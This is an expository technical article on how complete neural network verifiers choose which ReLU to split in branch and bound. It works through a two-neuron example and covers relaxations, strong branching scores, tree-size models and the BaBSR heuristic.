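# Branching heuristics for choosing which ReLU to split in neural network verification

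## What splitting a neuron does to a proof

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some region. The region might contain all images within a small distance of one photograph, and the requirement might be that the network gives them all the same label. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or an input that violates the requirement.

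Most complete verifiers divide the problem into cases. The networks they handle consist largely of linear layers separated by rectified linear units, or ReLUs. ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on (active) or off (inactive), and it is linear in each state. A verifier that cannot prove the requirement outright picks one neuron, fixes it on in one copy of the problem and off in another, and tries again on both. The rule for picking the neuron is the branching heuristic. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, warn that a poor pick does the most harm near the top of the search, where it can make the verifier repeat work in both halves.

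In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran an early realistic test on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that turns sensor readings into steering advice for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations with an intruder directly ahead.

### The property as the sign of a minimum

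Verifiers rewrite requirements like these as a single property, f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the region. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains how. If the correct label has to score higher than another label, an extra linear layer subtracts the other label's score from the correct label's, so the network outputs the margin between them. Requirements joined by "and" or "or" become minima and maxima, which further layers can compute. From here on, f means the network with these layers included, which outputs a single number.

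The property then holds exactly when the minimum of f over the region is not negative. Without the ReLUs, finding that minimum would be a linear program (minimizing a linear function under linear constraints), which standard solvers handle quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the ReLUs make the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

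A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to follow every step by hand:

f(x) = 3.3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

A is the first neuron and B is the second. The true minimum of f is 0.8, which occurs along the whole edge x₁ = 1, where neither neuron's input is negative and the two x₂ terms cancel. The property therefore holds, but a verifier has to prove this without knowing the minimum in advance.

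### Unstable neurons and the triangle

The verifier first computes pre-activation bounds for each ReLU. These are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value entering the ReLU, and they provably hold over the whole region. For neuron A, the input x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2]. For neuron B, the input x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 2.5].

If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and its output equals its input. If u is at most 0, it is off throughout the region and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can represent it exactly as a linear function. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable because the bounds don't rule out either state. Only unstable neurons are worth splitting, and both A and B are unstable.

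For an unstable neuron the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU by a relaxation, a convex set that contains the graph. The tightest one for a single neuron is a triangle, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes with three inequalities on the neuron's output y and input z:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ (u/(u−l))(z−l).

The last inequality is the upper line, which runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). It meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has height −ul/(u−l). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the same line in slope-and-intercept form, with this height as the intercept. The largest gap depends on where zero falls within the interval as well as on the interval's width. Bounds of [−2, 2]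 give a largest gap of 1, while bounds of [−0.1, 3.9], which are just as wide, give less than 0.1.

| Neuron | Input z | l | u | Upper line | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + x₂ | −2 | 2 | 0.5z + 1 | 1 |
| B | x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.625z + 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

### From triangles to a lower bound

Once every unstable ReLU is relaxed, the verifier can compute a provable lower bound on f. One way is to minimize f with a linear-programming solver, using the linear layers and triangles as constraints. This makes full use of the triangles, but it is slow on large networks and hard to parallelize on GPUs.

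Bound propagation takes less computation. It keeps one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU and passes linear functions backwards through the network. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version known as CROWN. At each ReLU layer, the verifier checks the sign of the coefficient that multiplies each neuron's output. If the coefficient is negative, a larger output lowers f, so the safe replacement is the upper line; if it is positive, the safe replacement is the lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer's inputs. The verifier then substitutes the preceding linear layer, which loses no accuracy, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021)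 likens this single backward pass to the gradient backpropagation used in training. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

In the example, both neurons enter f with coefficient −1, so both take their upper lines:

f(x) ≥ 3.3 − [0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1] − [0.625(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 0.9375]

= 1.05 − 1.125x₁ + 0.125x₂.

A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit. Here that means x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and the bound is 1.05 − 1.125 − 0.125 = −0.2. At this corner f equals 0.8, so the relaxation is too low there by 1. A linear program would also return −0.2, because minimizing f pushes both outputs to the upper lines of their triangles, so the lower sides do not affect the result.

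In deeper networks the lower sides do matter, and bound propagation has to choose among them. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that standard CROWN sets α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound, which requires repeated passes. It underlies α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

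The verifier computes pre-activation bounds the same way. For a neuron in a later layer, it treats the neuron's input as the output of a smaller network and bounds it from below and above, working forward one layer at a time. De Palma and colleagues point out that computing two bounds for every neuron can easily become the bottleneck, so verifiers typically use propagation methods that need little computation here, even when they use more for the final output.

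### The branch-and-bound loop

A lower bound of −0.2 proves nothing either way. The minimum of f might be negative, or the relaxation might simply be loose. Complete verifiers resolve the doubt with branch and bound, a general method of optimization that runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound for the current subproblem, beginning with the whole region.
2. If the bound is above 0, close the subproblem, since it cannot contain a violation.
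3. If it is not, choose an unstable neuron and split: make one child in which the neuron's input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0.
4. Take another open subproblem and repeat until none is left.

The verifier also evaluates f at particular inputs. A single input with f(x) < 0 refutes the property and ends the search. In the example, f is 0.8 at the corner (1, −1), a natural candidate, so that input does not refute the property.

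The subproblems form a tree whose root is the original problem. Each split adds two subproblems, so a tree with s splits contains 2s + 1 subproblems. This formula is useful for comparing papers, since some report the number of subproblems and others report the number of splits.

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a single linear function, and a linear program finds its exact minimum over the inputs consistent with those states. The method is therefore complete, but the search tree can grow exponentially, because N unstable neurons allow up to 2^N combinations of states. The example has at most four final cases and seven subproblems in all. An ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable could have up to about 2 × 10^90 final cases.

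Real trees stay far below that limit because many subproblems close early and fixing some neurons settles others. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to eliminate all the rest. The number of splits varied widely between properties. One property sets an upper bound on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, and attempts on four more networks ran out of time. One of the properties about an intruder directly ahead took fewer than 600 splits per network.

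### What changes in a child

Splitting a neuron immediately removes its triangle relaxation. In the active child the neuron's output is exactly z, and in the inactive child it is exactly 0, so the neuron contributes no relaxation error in either.

Splitting a neuron can also tighten the bounds in later layers. These layers receive an exact value where they used to receive a relaxed one, so recomputing their pre-activation bounds can give narrower intervals. This makes the triangles smaller and may show that some neurons are stable. Bunel, Lu and colleagues recompute the bounds after a split for this reason. Doing so for every layer takes a lot of computation, and they found that on some problems updating only some of the layers was enough.

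The split also restricts the inputs, which can help determine the states of other neurons in the same layer. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small example with two neurons whose inputs are 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. Fixing the first neuron off forces x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and the second neuron is off too. The network's output is then constant in that child. Splitting the second neuron first determines only which of x₁ and x₂ is larger, and leaves the first neuron's state open in both children.

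Whether a verifier benefits from such restrictions depends on how it computes bounds. A linear program can include z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 as an additional constraint. Plain CROWN can drop the triangle, but it still minimizes over the original input region, including inputs that the split has ruled out. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this makes the bounds looser than necessary. The verifier can also fail to detect that a combination of splits is impossible, so it loses completeness unless it runs a separate, slow check. *Beta-CROWN* adds an adjustable multiplier for each split constraint to the backward pass. With these multipliers, branch and bound ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions built on linear programs.

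Tighter pre-activation bounds do not always produce a better result under CROWN. The choice of α depends on l and u, so a small improvement in either can switch the lower line from one slope to another, and Davis and colleagues note that the resulting bounds can become looser. The parent's lower bound remains valid for both children, so a verifier can always use it instead, but then the split may not have improved the bound.

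### Two trees for one property

The example network needs at least one split, and either A or B can be split first. The two neurons look similar because both intervals have width 4, both neurons enter f with the coefficient −1, and their largest errors are 1 for A and 0.9375 for B. Splitting B also tightens the bounds of A in the child where B is off. There, x₂ is at least x₁ + 0.5, which confines the input of A to [−1.5, 1.5] and cuts A's largest error to 0.75. Splitting A does not change the bounds of B.

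Splitting A first finishes the proof with 3 subproblems (the root and two children that both close). Splitting B first takes 5, because one child stays open and the verifier has to split A there anyway. The counts are the same whether the lower bounds come from a linear program or from a backward pass. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a similar difference can recur at every level of the tree.

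Early solvers did not estimate how much a split would raise the lower bound. Ehlers's program, Planet, combines a linear-programming solver with a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. The SAT solver chooses which neuron to split using its general-purpose rule for selecting variables. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every variable, repairs neurons whose output does not match their input, and splits a neuron only after five repairs, a threshold its developers found by experiment. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018) recast both programs as forms of branch and bound, which let researchers replace the rule for choosing a neuron and compare alternatives without changing the rest of the solver.

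## What makes a split good, and what it costs to find out

In strong branching, a verifier tests every candidate split before choosing one. For each unstable neuron, it computes one lower bound with the neuron fixed active and another with it fixed inactive. It then turns each pair of bounds into a score and splits the neuron with the highest score. Strong branching is the standard that faster branching heuristics are designed to match.

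Strong branching comes from integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables required to be whole numbers. Integer programming solvers also use branch and bound. They drop the whole-number requirement, solve the remaining linear program, and split on a variable that should be whole but came out fractional. One child limits the variable to the whole numbers below that value, the other to those above. ReLU verification fits this form if each unstable neuron gets a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so much of the research on branching carries over. Achterberg's *Constraint Integer Programming* traces strong branching to work on the traveling salesman problem and describes most other rules in the literature as attempts to estimate quickly what strong branching measures.

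### Child bounds in the example network

The root bound of the example network was −0.2. In the child where A is active, only B keeps its upper line:

f(x) ≥ 3.3 − (x₁ + x₂) − [0.625(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 0.9375]

= 2.05 − 1.625x₁ − 0.375x₂.

The minimum over the box is 0.05, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. In the child where A is inactive, A's term is zero and the bound becomes 2.05 − 0.625x₁ + 0.625x₂, which is at least 0.8. Both minimums are positive, so neither child needs further splitting.

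If the verifier splits B instead, the active child has the bound 1.8 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its minimum is −0.2, the same as at the root. The bound does not improve because the root relaxation had its minimum at the corner (1, −1), where relaxing B caused no error. B's input there is 2.5, its upper limit, where the upper line meets the ReLU. A's input there is 0, where its triangle is tallest, so the whole error of 1 came from A.

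In the child where B is inactive, the bound is 2.3 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at least 1.3. A linear program that also used this child's tighter bounds on A would give 1.8, but either bound is enough to close the child.

| Neuron split | Bound if active | Bound if inactive | Gains over −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.25 and 1 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0 and 1.5 |

### Merging two children into one number

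A gain is the amount by which a child's lower bound exceeds its parent's. Each candidate has two gains, one for each child, and the choice between A and B depends on how the verifier combines them.

| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gain | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| Larger gain | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Sum of gains | 1.25 | 1.5 | B |
| Product of gains | 0.25 | about 0 | A |

Scoring by the sum of the gains or by the larger gain selects B, the worse split, because B raises one child far above 0. Integer-programming solvers long used a weighted average, (1 − μ) times the smaller gain plus μ times the larger. With μ = 1/6, a common setting, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.25. The two tie at μ = 1/3, and B scores higher for any larger μ.

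Achterberg proposed the product instead. He replaces any gain below 0.000001 with that value before multiplying, so the product can still rank candidates with one zero gain by their other gain. He compared the rules on ten sets of integer programs in the solver SCIP. On average, the smaller gain led to 31% more subproblems than the product, the weighted average with μ = 1/6 to 34% more, the plain average to 76% more, and the larger gain to 130% more. On one of the ten sets, however, the plain average led to 35% fewer subproblems than the product. Most of the gains in these runs were estimates from earlier splits, so the comparison is better evidence about how to merge the two gains than about strong branching.

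Verification has an advantage that general integer programming lacks. An integer-programming solver usually has to discover the optimal value as it goes, whereas a verifier's target is 0 from the start. The distance from the parent's bound L up to 0 is the gap, and any gain beyond the gap is useless. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, built this into a score they call relative improvement. With L₁ and L₂ as the children's bounds, it is

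m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The term min(L₁, 0) − L is the first child's gain, capped at the gap. The score m is therefore the average of the two capped gains, as a fraction of the gap. It is 0 if neither child improves and 1 if both close the gap. For A it is (0 + 0 + 0.4)/0.4 = 1, and for B it is (−0.2 + 0 + 0.4)/0.4 = 0.5. The cap reverses the ranking given by the plain sum. Lu and Kumar also tried the minimum and the maximum of the two child bounds, among other measures, and found that m worked best, though they give no figures for the comparison.

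### Why balance matters

A simple model shows why two moderate gains usually beat one large and one small. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, suppose that every split raises one child's bound by a and the other's by b, wherever it occurs in the tree. The number of subproblems needed to close a gap G is then

t(G) = 1 + t(G − a) + t(G − b), with t(G) = 1 when G ≤ 0.

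If G = 10 and every split gains 5 in both children, each child of the first split has a gap of 5 and needs 3 subproblems, so t(10) = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. With gains of 2 and 8, the sum is the same, but the child that gained 2 still has a gap of 8. In this case t(2) = 3, t(4) = 5, t(6) = 7 and t(8) = 9, so t(10) = 1 + 9 + 3 = 13.

The difference compounds as the gap grows. For large gaps, each additional unit of gap multiplies the tree's size by a nearly constant factor φ, which solves φ^b − φ^(b−a) = 1, where a is the smaller gain and b the larger. Le Bodic and Nemhauser calculate φ for several pairs of gains that add up to 16, including 1.0926 for gains of 6 and 10 and 1.1468 for gains of 1 and 15. An extra 100 units of gap would make the first tree about 7,000 times larger and the second about 890,000 times larger.

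Relative improvement only partly reflects this. A lopsided split that closes one child and leaves the other at the parent's bound has m = 0.5, as does an even split that brings both children halfway to 0. Suppose the gap is 10 and every later split gains 5 on each side. The lopsided split then leads to 9 subproblems in all and the even one to 7. The product of capped gains would differ between the two splits, at 0 for the lopsided one and 25 for the even one.

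### Why the largest gain need not give the smallest tree

Strong branching picks the best split for the next step, as measured by whichever score it uses. For several reasons, this may not be the best split for the whole tree.

One problem with the product is that, like the sum in the example, it counts gain beyond what is needed to close the gap. Shah and Dey (2025), in *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information*, give a case with a gap of 1, where one candidate has gains of 0.6 and 1.8 and the other has gains of 0.9 and 1. Both close one child, and the second candidate leaves less to do in the other child, but the first has the higher product (1.08 against 0.9). Capping the gains at 1 changes the products to 0.6 and 0.9, so the second candidate is chosen.

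Capping can also make the solver choose the worse split. Suppose the gap is still 1, one candidate has gains of 0.7 and 0.9, and another gains 0.6 in one child while the other child is infeasible (no input satisfies its constraints). The capped products are 0.63 and 0.6, so the solver picks the first candidate, which closes neither child. Lu and Kumar's average gives both candidates 0.8. If every child still open needs one more split, the first candidate leads to 7 subproblems and the second to 5.

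Shah and Dey tested these ideas on 14 types of integer program. Capping alone changed the average tree size by 1% or less. Capping and also giving the larger gain more weight, by raising it to the power 0.7 and the smaller one to the power 0.3, shrank trees by 13.3% on average when the solver was given the optimal value in advance, and by 7.4% when its best known value was 10% off. The same weights without the cap made trees 3.8% larger. A verifier's target is always given in advance, as in the more favorable condition, but none of the 14 types involved neural networks.

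The best split also depends on how much of the gap remains. Le Bodic and Nemhauser consider a gap of 7 and two candidates that a solver can use repeatedly, one with gains of 2 and 5 and the other with gains of 3 and 3. Splitting only on the first takes 11 subproblems, and splitting only on the second takes 15. The smallest tree has 9 and uses the first candidate except when the remaining gap is 3, because the second then closes both children at once. The uncapped product of the gains always ranks the first candidate higher (10 against 9), so it never leads to this tree. If the gains are capped at the remaining gap, both the product and Lu and Kumar's average switch to the second candidate when the gap is 3.

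When the gap is large, a less balanced split can produce a smaller tree. Gains of 10 and 10 have a slightly higher product than gains of 2 and 49, and they give smaller trees for gaps up to 40. But for a gap of 1,000, the balanced tree is 323 million times larger. It doubles at each of 100 levels, whereas a path in the other tree can include at most 21 of the large gains before the gap is closed, so most paths end early. Le Bodic and Nemhauser used their model to build scores that correct for this. In SCIP, these scores cut time and tree size by about 5% on a set of hard benchmark problems, which suggests that such extreme cases have limited influence in practice.

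These examples all assume fixed gains, but in a real network one split can change what later splits would gain. Scores based only on the immediate children miss this, so Davis and colleagues simulate further splits below each candidate. The problem is hard even with fixed gains. A neuron can be split only once on any path through the tree, and Le Bodic and Nemhauser proved that with limits of this kind, deciding whether a tree of a given size exists is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

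Even so, strong branching comes fairly close to the best possible tree in the cases researchers have been able to check. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) computed optimal trees for ten types of integer program in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*. On average, strong branching with the product score stayed within a factor of two of the optimal tree size on every type. For a lot-sizing problem, which schedules production, optimal trees averaged 112 subproblems, compared with 131 for strong branching and 652 for random choice. However, the method for finding optimal trees takes exponential time, so these problems had at most 20 binary variables, far fewer than the unstable neurons in most verification problems.

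Dey and colleagues also constructed a family of problems on which strong branching does very badly. With 40 binary variables, strong branching creates at least 2,097,151 subproblems, while another tree has at most 81. The smaller tree splits on variables that strong branching never considers because they already have whole-number values in the linear program's solution.

### The cost of a decision

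With K candidates, strong branching computes 2K lower bounds for each split. The verifier can keep the two bounds for the neuron it chooses, which it needs anyway. A rule that took no time to choose a neuron would compute only 2 bounds per split. Assuming every bound takes equally long, strong branching matches that rule's total running time only if it reduces the number of splits by a factor of K.

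In integer programming, the tests are often quicker than that assumption implies, because a solver can restart from the parent's solution. In Achterberg's measurements in SCIP, random choice produced about 26 times as many subproblems as full strong branching and took about 1.7 times as long. SCIP's default rule, which mostly estimates the gains, produced four times as many subproblems as full strong branching but took about half the time.

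Part of the reduction in subproblems is a side effect of testing candidates. If a test shows that one child closes, the solver can fix the variable to its other value without adding a split to the tree. In the example network, testing B shows that its inactive child closes, so the verifier can fix B active and finish by splitting A, for 3 counted subproblems instead of 5. *Measuring the impact of branching rules for mixed-integer programming* argues that such side effects make tree size a flawed measure of branching rules, and proposes a measure that separates them from better choices.

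Strong branching is much less practical for ReLU networks because each decision takes so long. Lu and Kumar ran it on networks that classify small images, to collect training data for a learned heuristic. On CIFAR-10, their smallest network had 3,172 ReLUs, and a typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable neurons. They tested only about 140 of these, some chosen by a fast heuristic and some at random, and still needed roughly 200 seconds per decision. At that rate, testing all 1,300 would take about half an hour for a single split, and their experiments allowed one hour for an entire property. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, testing 80 of about 480 unstable neurons took roughly 45 seconds.

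The time needed to test each candidate also rises with the size of the network. While verifying the CIFAR-10 properties, Lu and Kumar measured an average of 1.1 seconds per linear program on the smallest network. The average was 4.9 seconds on a wider network with 6,244 ReLUs and 9.6 seconds on a deeper one with 6,756. Larger networks usually have more unstable neurons as well, so the total time is multiplied by increases in both the number of candidates and the time per candidate.

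Integer-programming solvers reduce the computation by recording the gains from earlier splits. For each variable they keep a pseudocost, the average gain per unit of change in that variable. Estimating a new gain then takes only a few arithmetic operations. But at the top of the tree, where choices matter most, there are no earlier splits to average. In verification, Lu and Kumar found that one poor choice tended to lead to another, because the information the heuristic used was much the same for the children as for their parent.

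*Branching rules revisited* (Achterberg, Koch and Martin, 2004) combined the two methods as reliability branching, which uses strong branching on a variable until its pseudocost is based on enough observations. SCIP normally requires eight observations in each direction. It tests the candidates with the best estimates first, stops when eight in a row fail to improve on the best score so far, and tests at most 100 per split. In Achterberg's measurements, reliability branching took 6% longer than SCIP's default, while pseudocosts alone took 33% longer.

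Faster bounds also help. De Palma and colleagues can solve several hundred bounding problems at once on a single GPU. But a verifier also needs that capacity for the open subproblems, and each candidate split it tests adds two bounding problems. They point out that there are so many ReLUs to choose from that the best hand-designed heuristic before theirs prioritized speed over accuracy.

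## Scoring every neuron in one backward pass: BaBSR

BaBSR estimates the gain from every possible split in a single backward pass through the network. The name is short for branch and bound with smart ReLU branching. Bunel and colleagues named a complete verifier BaBSR, but later authors often use the name for the branching heuristic alone.

The heuristic approximates strong branching in two stages. The first replaces the linear programs with a bound that takes only one backward pass. The second estimates only the part of the change in the bound that happens at the split neuron, which avoids computing a separate bound for each child.

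Bunel and colleagues also tried the first stage alone in BaBSB, a verifier that splits the ranges of the inputs instead of neurons. To choose a split, BaBSB computes a quick bound for each half of every input's range, then splits the input whose worse half has the highest bound. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so each decision takes ten bounds. BaBSB settled 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties with a one-hour limit for each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% with a two-hour limit. Tighter bounds explain part of the difference, but the branching rule also mattered. On 20 of the properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as a similar verifier that always halved the widest range.

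Scoring neurons with the same method would take up to 2,600 backward passes per split in Lu and Kumar's typical CIFAR-10 subproblem. The second stage of the approximation reduces this to one.

### The bound behind the score

The quick bound comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They wanted to train networks with guaranteed robustness, which required a new bound at every training step, and a linear-programming solver was too slow for that. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions each give a lower bound on the first problem's minimum. Wong and Kolter proved that the dual of the triangle relaxation is itself structured like a network, so one backward pass produces a feasible solution and therefore a bound.

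Wong and Kolter's backward pass differs from CROWN's only in the lower bound it uses for each unstable ReLU. Their lower line has slope u/(u−l), parallel to the upper line, while CROWN's has slope 0 or 1. The pass therefore multiplies each unstable neuron's coefficient by u/(u−l), whatever the coefficient's sign.

The pass calculates two numbers for each neuron. The first is the backward coefficient λ, which measures how strongly the neuron's output pulls f down. If λ is 2, raising the output by 1 lowers the relaxed f by 2. The second number, ν, is the coefficient that remains after the pass goes back through the ReLU. The calculation runs as follows:

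1. Set ν = −1 at the output.
2. For each neuron in the layer before, multiply the next layer's ν values by the weights that connect them to the neuron. The sum is λ.
3. Set ν = 0 if the neuron is inactive, ν = λ if it is active, and ν = (u/(u−l))λ if it is unstable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The resulting lower bound is

c − Σ νb + Σ (ul/(u−l)) max(λ, 0) + I.

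Here c is the constant in the output layer, and b is a neuron's bias, the constant added to the weighted sum that forms the neuron's input. The first sum covers all neurons and the second covers only the unstable ones. Because l is negative, the second sum lowers the bound. Each of its terms is λ times the height of the neuron's triangle. The input term I is the minimum of the remaining linear function of the inputs over the region.

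In the example network, λ is 1 for both neurons because each enters f with the coefficient −1. Neuron A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of 0.5. The constant c is 3.3, from which the bias terms subtract 0.3125, the triangles subtract 1 and 0.9375, and the input term subtracts 1.25. The total is −0.2, the same as the CROWN bound.

De Palma and colleagues write out the bound for any pair of lines above and below an activation function. It still has an input term, an output constant and separate terms for each neuron.

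### What changes at the split neuron

Splitting a neuron changes its own terms in a simple way. Suppose λ is above 0. While the neuron is unstable, it contributes −(u/(u−l))λb + (ul/(u−l))λ to the bound. Fixing it inactive sets ν to 0 and removes the triangle, so both terms disappear. The bound changes by

(u/(u−l))λb − (ul/(u−l))λ.

Fixing the neuron active also removes the triangle, but it sets ν to λ and leaves a bias term of −λb. The change is then

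(u/(u−l))λb − (ul/(u−l))λ − λb.

These are the estimated gains for the two children. Bunel and colleagues take the smaller of them and score the neuron by its absolute value. Their formula also covers neurons with λ below 0:

s = | min( (u/(u−l))λb, (u/(u−l) − 1)λb ) − (ul/(u−l)) max(λ, 0) |.

The verifier splits the neuron with the highest s. The published score uses the smaller of the two children's gains, though Bunel and colleagues also mention using the larger gain or the product of the two.

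The estimate ignores how the split affects the rest of the network. A new value of ν at the split neuron changes the input term and the λ values of neurons in earlier layers, which in turn change those neurons' bias and triangle terms. The split may also tighten the pre-activation bounds in later layers.

This omission allows one pass to score every neuron. If the verifier updated the earlier layers for each candidate, it would need a new partial pass for each child. With everything else fixed, all candidates share the λ values from one pass, and each score takes only a few arithmetic operations on λ, b, l and u.

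Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that, across their data sets, the neuron's own terms generally accounted for most of the improvement when the weights and biases within each layer had similar magnitudes. They do not report how often this held or how large the errors were.

### Estimated and true gains

In the example network, A has a bias of 0 and its triangle has a height of 1, so both estimated gains are 1 and A scores 1. For B, the estimated gain is 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.9375 = 1.25 for the inactive child and 0.5 less, or 0.75, for the active child. B therefore scores 0.75, and BaBSR chooses A, which is the better split.

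The example has only one layer of ReLUs, and if the verifier keeps the old pre-activation bounds, splitting one neuron doesn't change the other's terms in the formula. The whole difference between the estimated and true gains therefore comes from the input term.

| Child | Estimated gain | Change in input term | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| A inactive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
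| B active | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B inactive | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The estimates for the active children are much too high. With A fixed active, the coefficient of its input rises from 0.5 to 1. The inputs can then lower f further, which cancels most of the benefit of removing the triangle. The ranking is still right because the error is the same for both neurons' active children. The choice also depends on scoring each neuron by the smaller of its two estimated gains, because the two estimates sum to 2 for both neurons.

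### How the bias can mislead the score

The score depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose x₁ and x₂ ran from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, with the biases adjusted so that f took the same values. A's input would become x₁ + x₂ − 2, with a bias of −2, while B's bias would stay at 0.5. The pre-activation bounds, the lower bound on f and the true gains would not change.

But A's estimated gains would become 0 for the inactive child and 2 for the active one. A would score 0 and B would still score 0.75, so BaBSR would choose B and the proof would take five subproblems instead of three. A's score changes because the change of scale moves part of the bound from the input term into the bias terms, and the score uses only the bias terms.

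For λ above 0, the two estimates simplify to

inactive: λu(b − l)/(u−l), and active: −λl(u − b)/(u−l).

Both estimates are at least 0 exactly when b lies between l and u. The bias b is the value that enters the neuron when all its inputs are zero, and zero may lie well outside the region. For example, a pixel that varies only between 0.7 and 0.9 never reaches zero. In such cases b can fall below l or above u, which makes one of the estimates negative.

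Taking the absolute value can turn such an estimate into a high score. If x₁ ran from 4 to 6 in the example, again with adjusted biases, the smaller estimates would be −1.5 for A and −1.875 for B. The scores would be 1.5 and 1.875, and BaBSR would choose B because its predicted loss is larger.

When λ is below 0, the triangle term is zero and only the bias terms remain, so a neuron with no bias scores 0. This is less of a problem when the verifier computes its lower bounds by linear programming, as BaBSR does, because minimizing f pushes such a neuron's output down onto the lower sides of its triangle. Those sides coincide with the ReLU, so the neuron adds no error of its own at that point.

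### Near-zero scores and sparse layers

Bunel and colleagues found that the scores were likely to be poor guides when all of them were close to zero. In that case they recommend another rule, such as choosing at random with a preference for certain layers. Later descriptions of BaBSR specify a threshold. If the highest score falls below it, the verifier chooses by a backup score instead:

t = −(ul/(u−l)) max(λ, 0).

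The backup score is λ times the height of the triangle, without the bias terms. In the example it is 1 for A and 0.9375 for B, and both values stay the same when the inputs run from 0 to 2, so ranking by the backup score would select A in both versions. But the verifier uses it only when every main score is below a near-zero threshold. B's main score is 0.75, so the verifier would still mistakenly choose B. The backup score also gives one number for the whole split rather than one for each child.

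A second adjustment concerns convolution layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The weight matrix of such a layer is mostly zeros, so Bunel and colleagues call the layer sparse. They found that splitting neurons in the sparsest layer often raised the lower bound less than splitting neurons elsewhere. BaBSR therefore splits neurons in a large convolution layer with small patches only once the scores in all other layers are relatively small.

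This rule can exclude most of the candidates. Bunel and colleagues ran their main tests on two networks. In the smaller one, the first convolution layer contains 784 of the 1,226 ReLUs, and each takes input from at most 16 of the image's 784 pixels. In the larger one, the first layer contains 3,136 of the 4,804 ReLUs. Because the rule is based on observation and not derived from the bound, a verifier's developer would need to check it again on a different architecture.

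### Tests on two MNIST networks

Both test networks classify MNIST digits and have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Each property states that the predicted label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most ε. Bunel and colleagues varied ε so that each network had both easy and hard properties. They built the smaller network because linear programs on the larger one took so long that a verifier could make only a few splits before running out of time.

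| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Properties | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Range of ε | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Time per linear program | 0.17 seconds | more than 2 seconds |
| Time limit per property | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Most splits possible in an hour | about 10,600 | fewer than 900 |

The last row assumes two linear programs per split and no time spent on anything else.

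After choosing a neuron, BaBSR sets l to 0 in one child and u to 0 in the other, then updates the pre-activation bounds in later layers. It computes these bounds with two fast methods and keeps the tighter result. One is Wong and Kolter's bound, and the other is interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst case of each input to a neuron separately. BaBSR uses a linear program only for the final lower bound. Bunel and colleagues accepted looser bounds, and therefore more subproblems, because each subproblem would take much less time.

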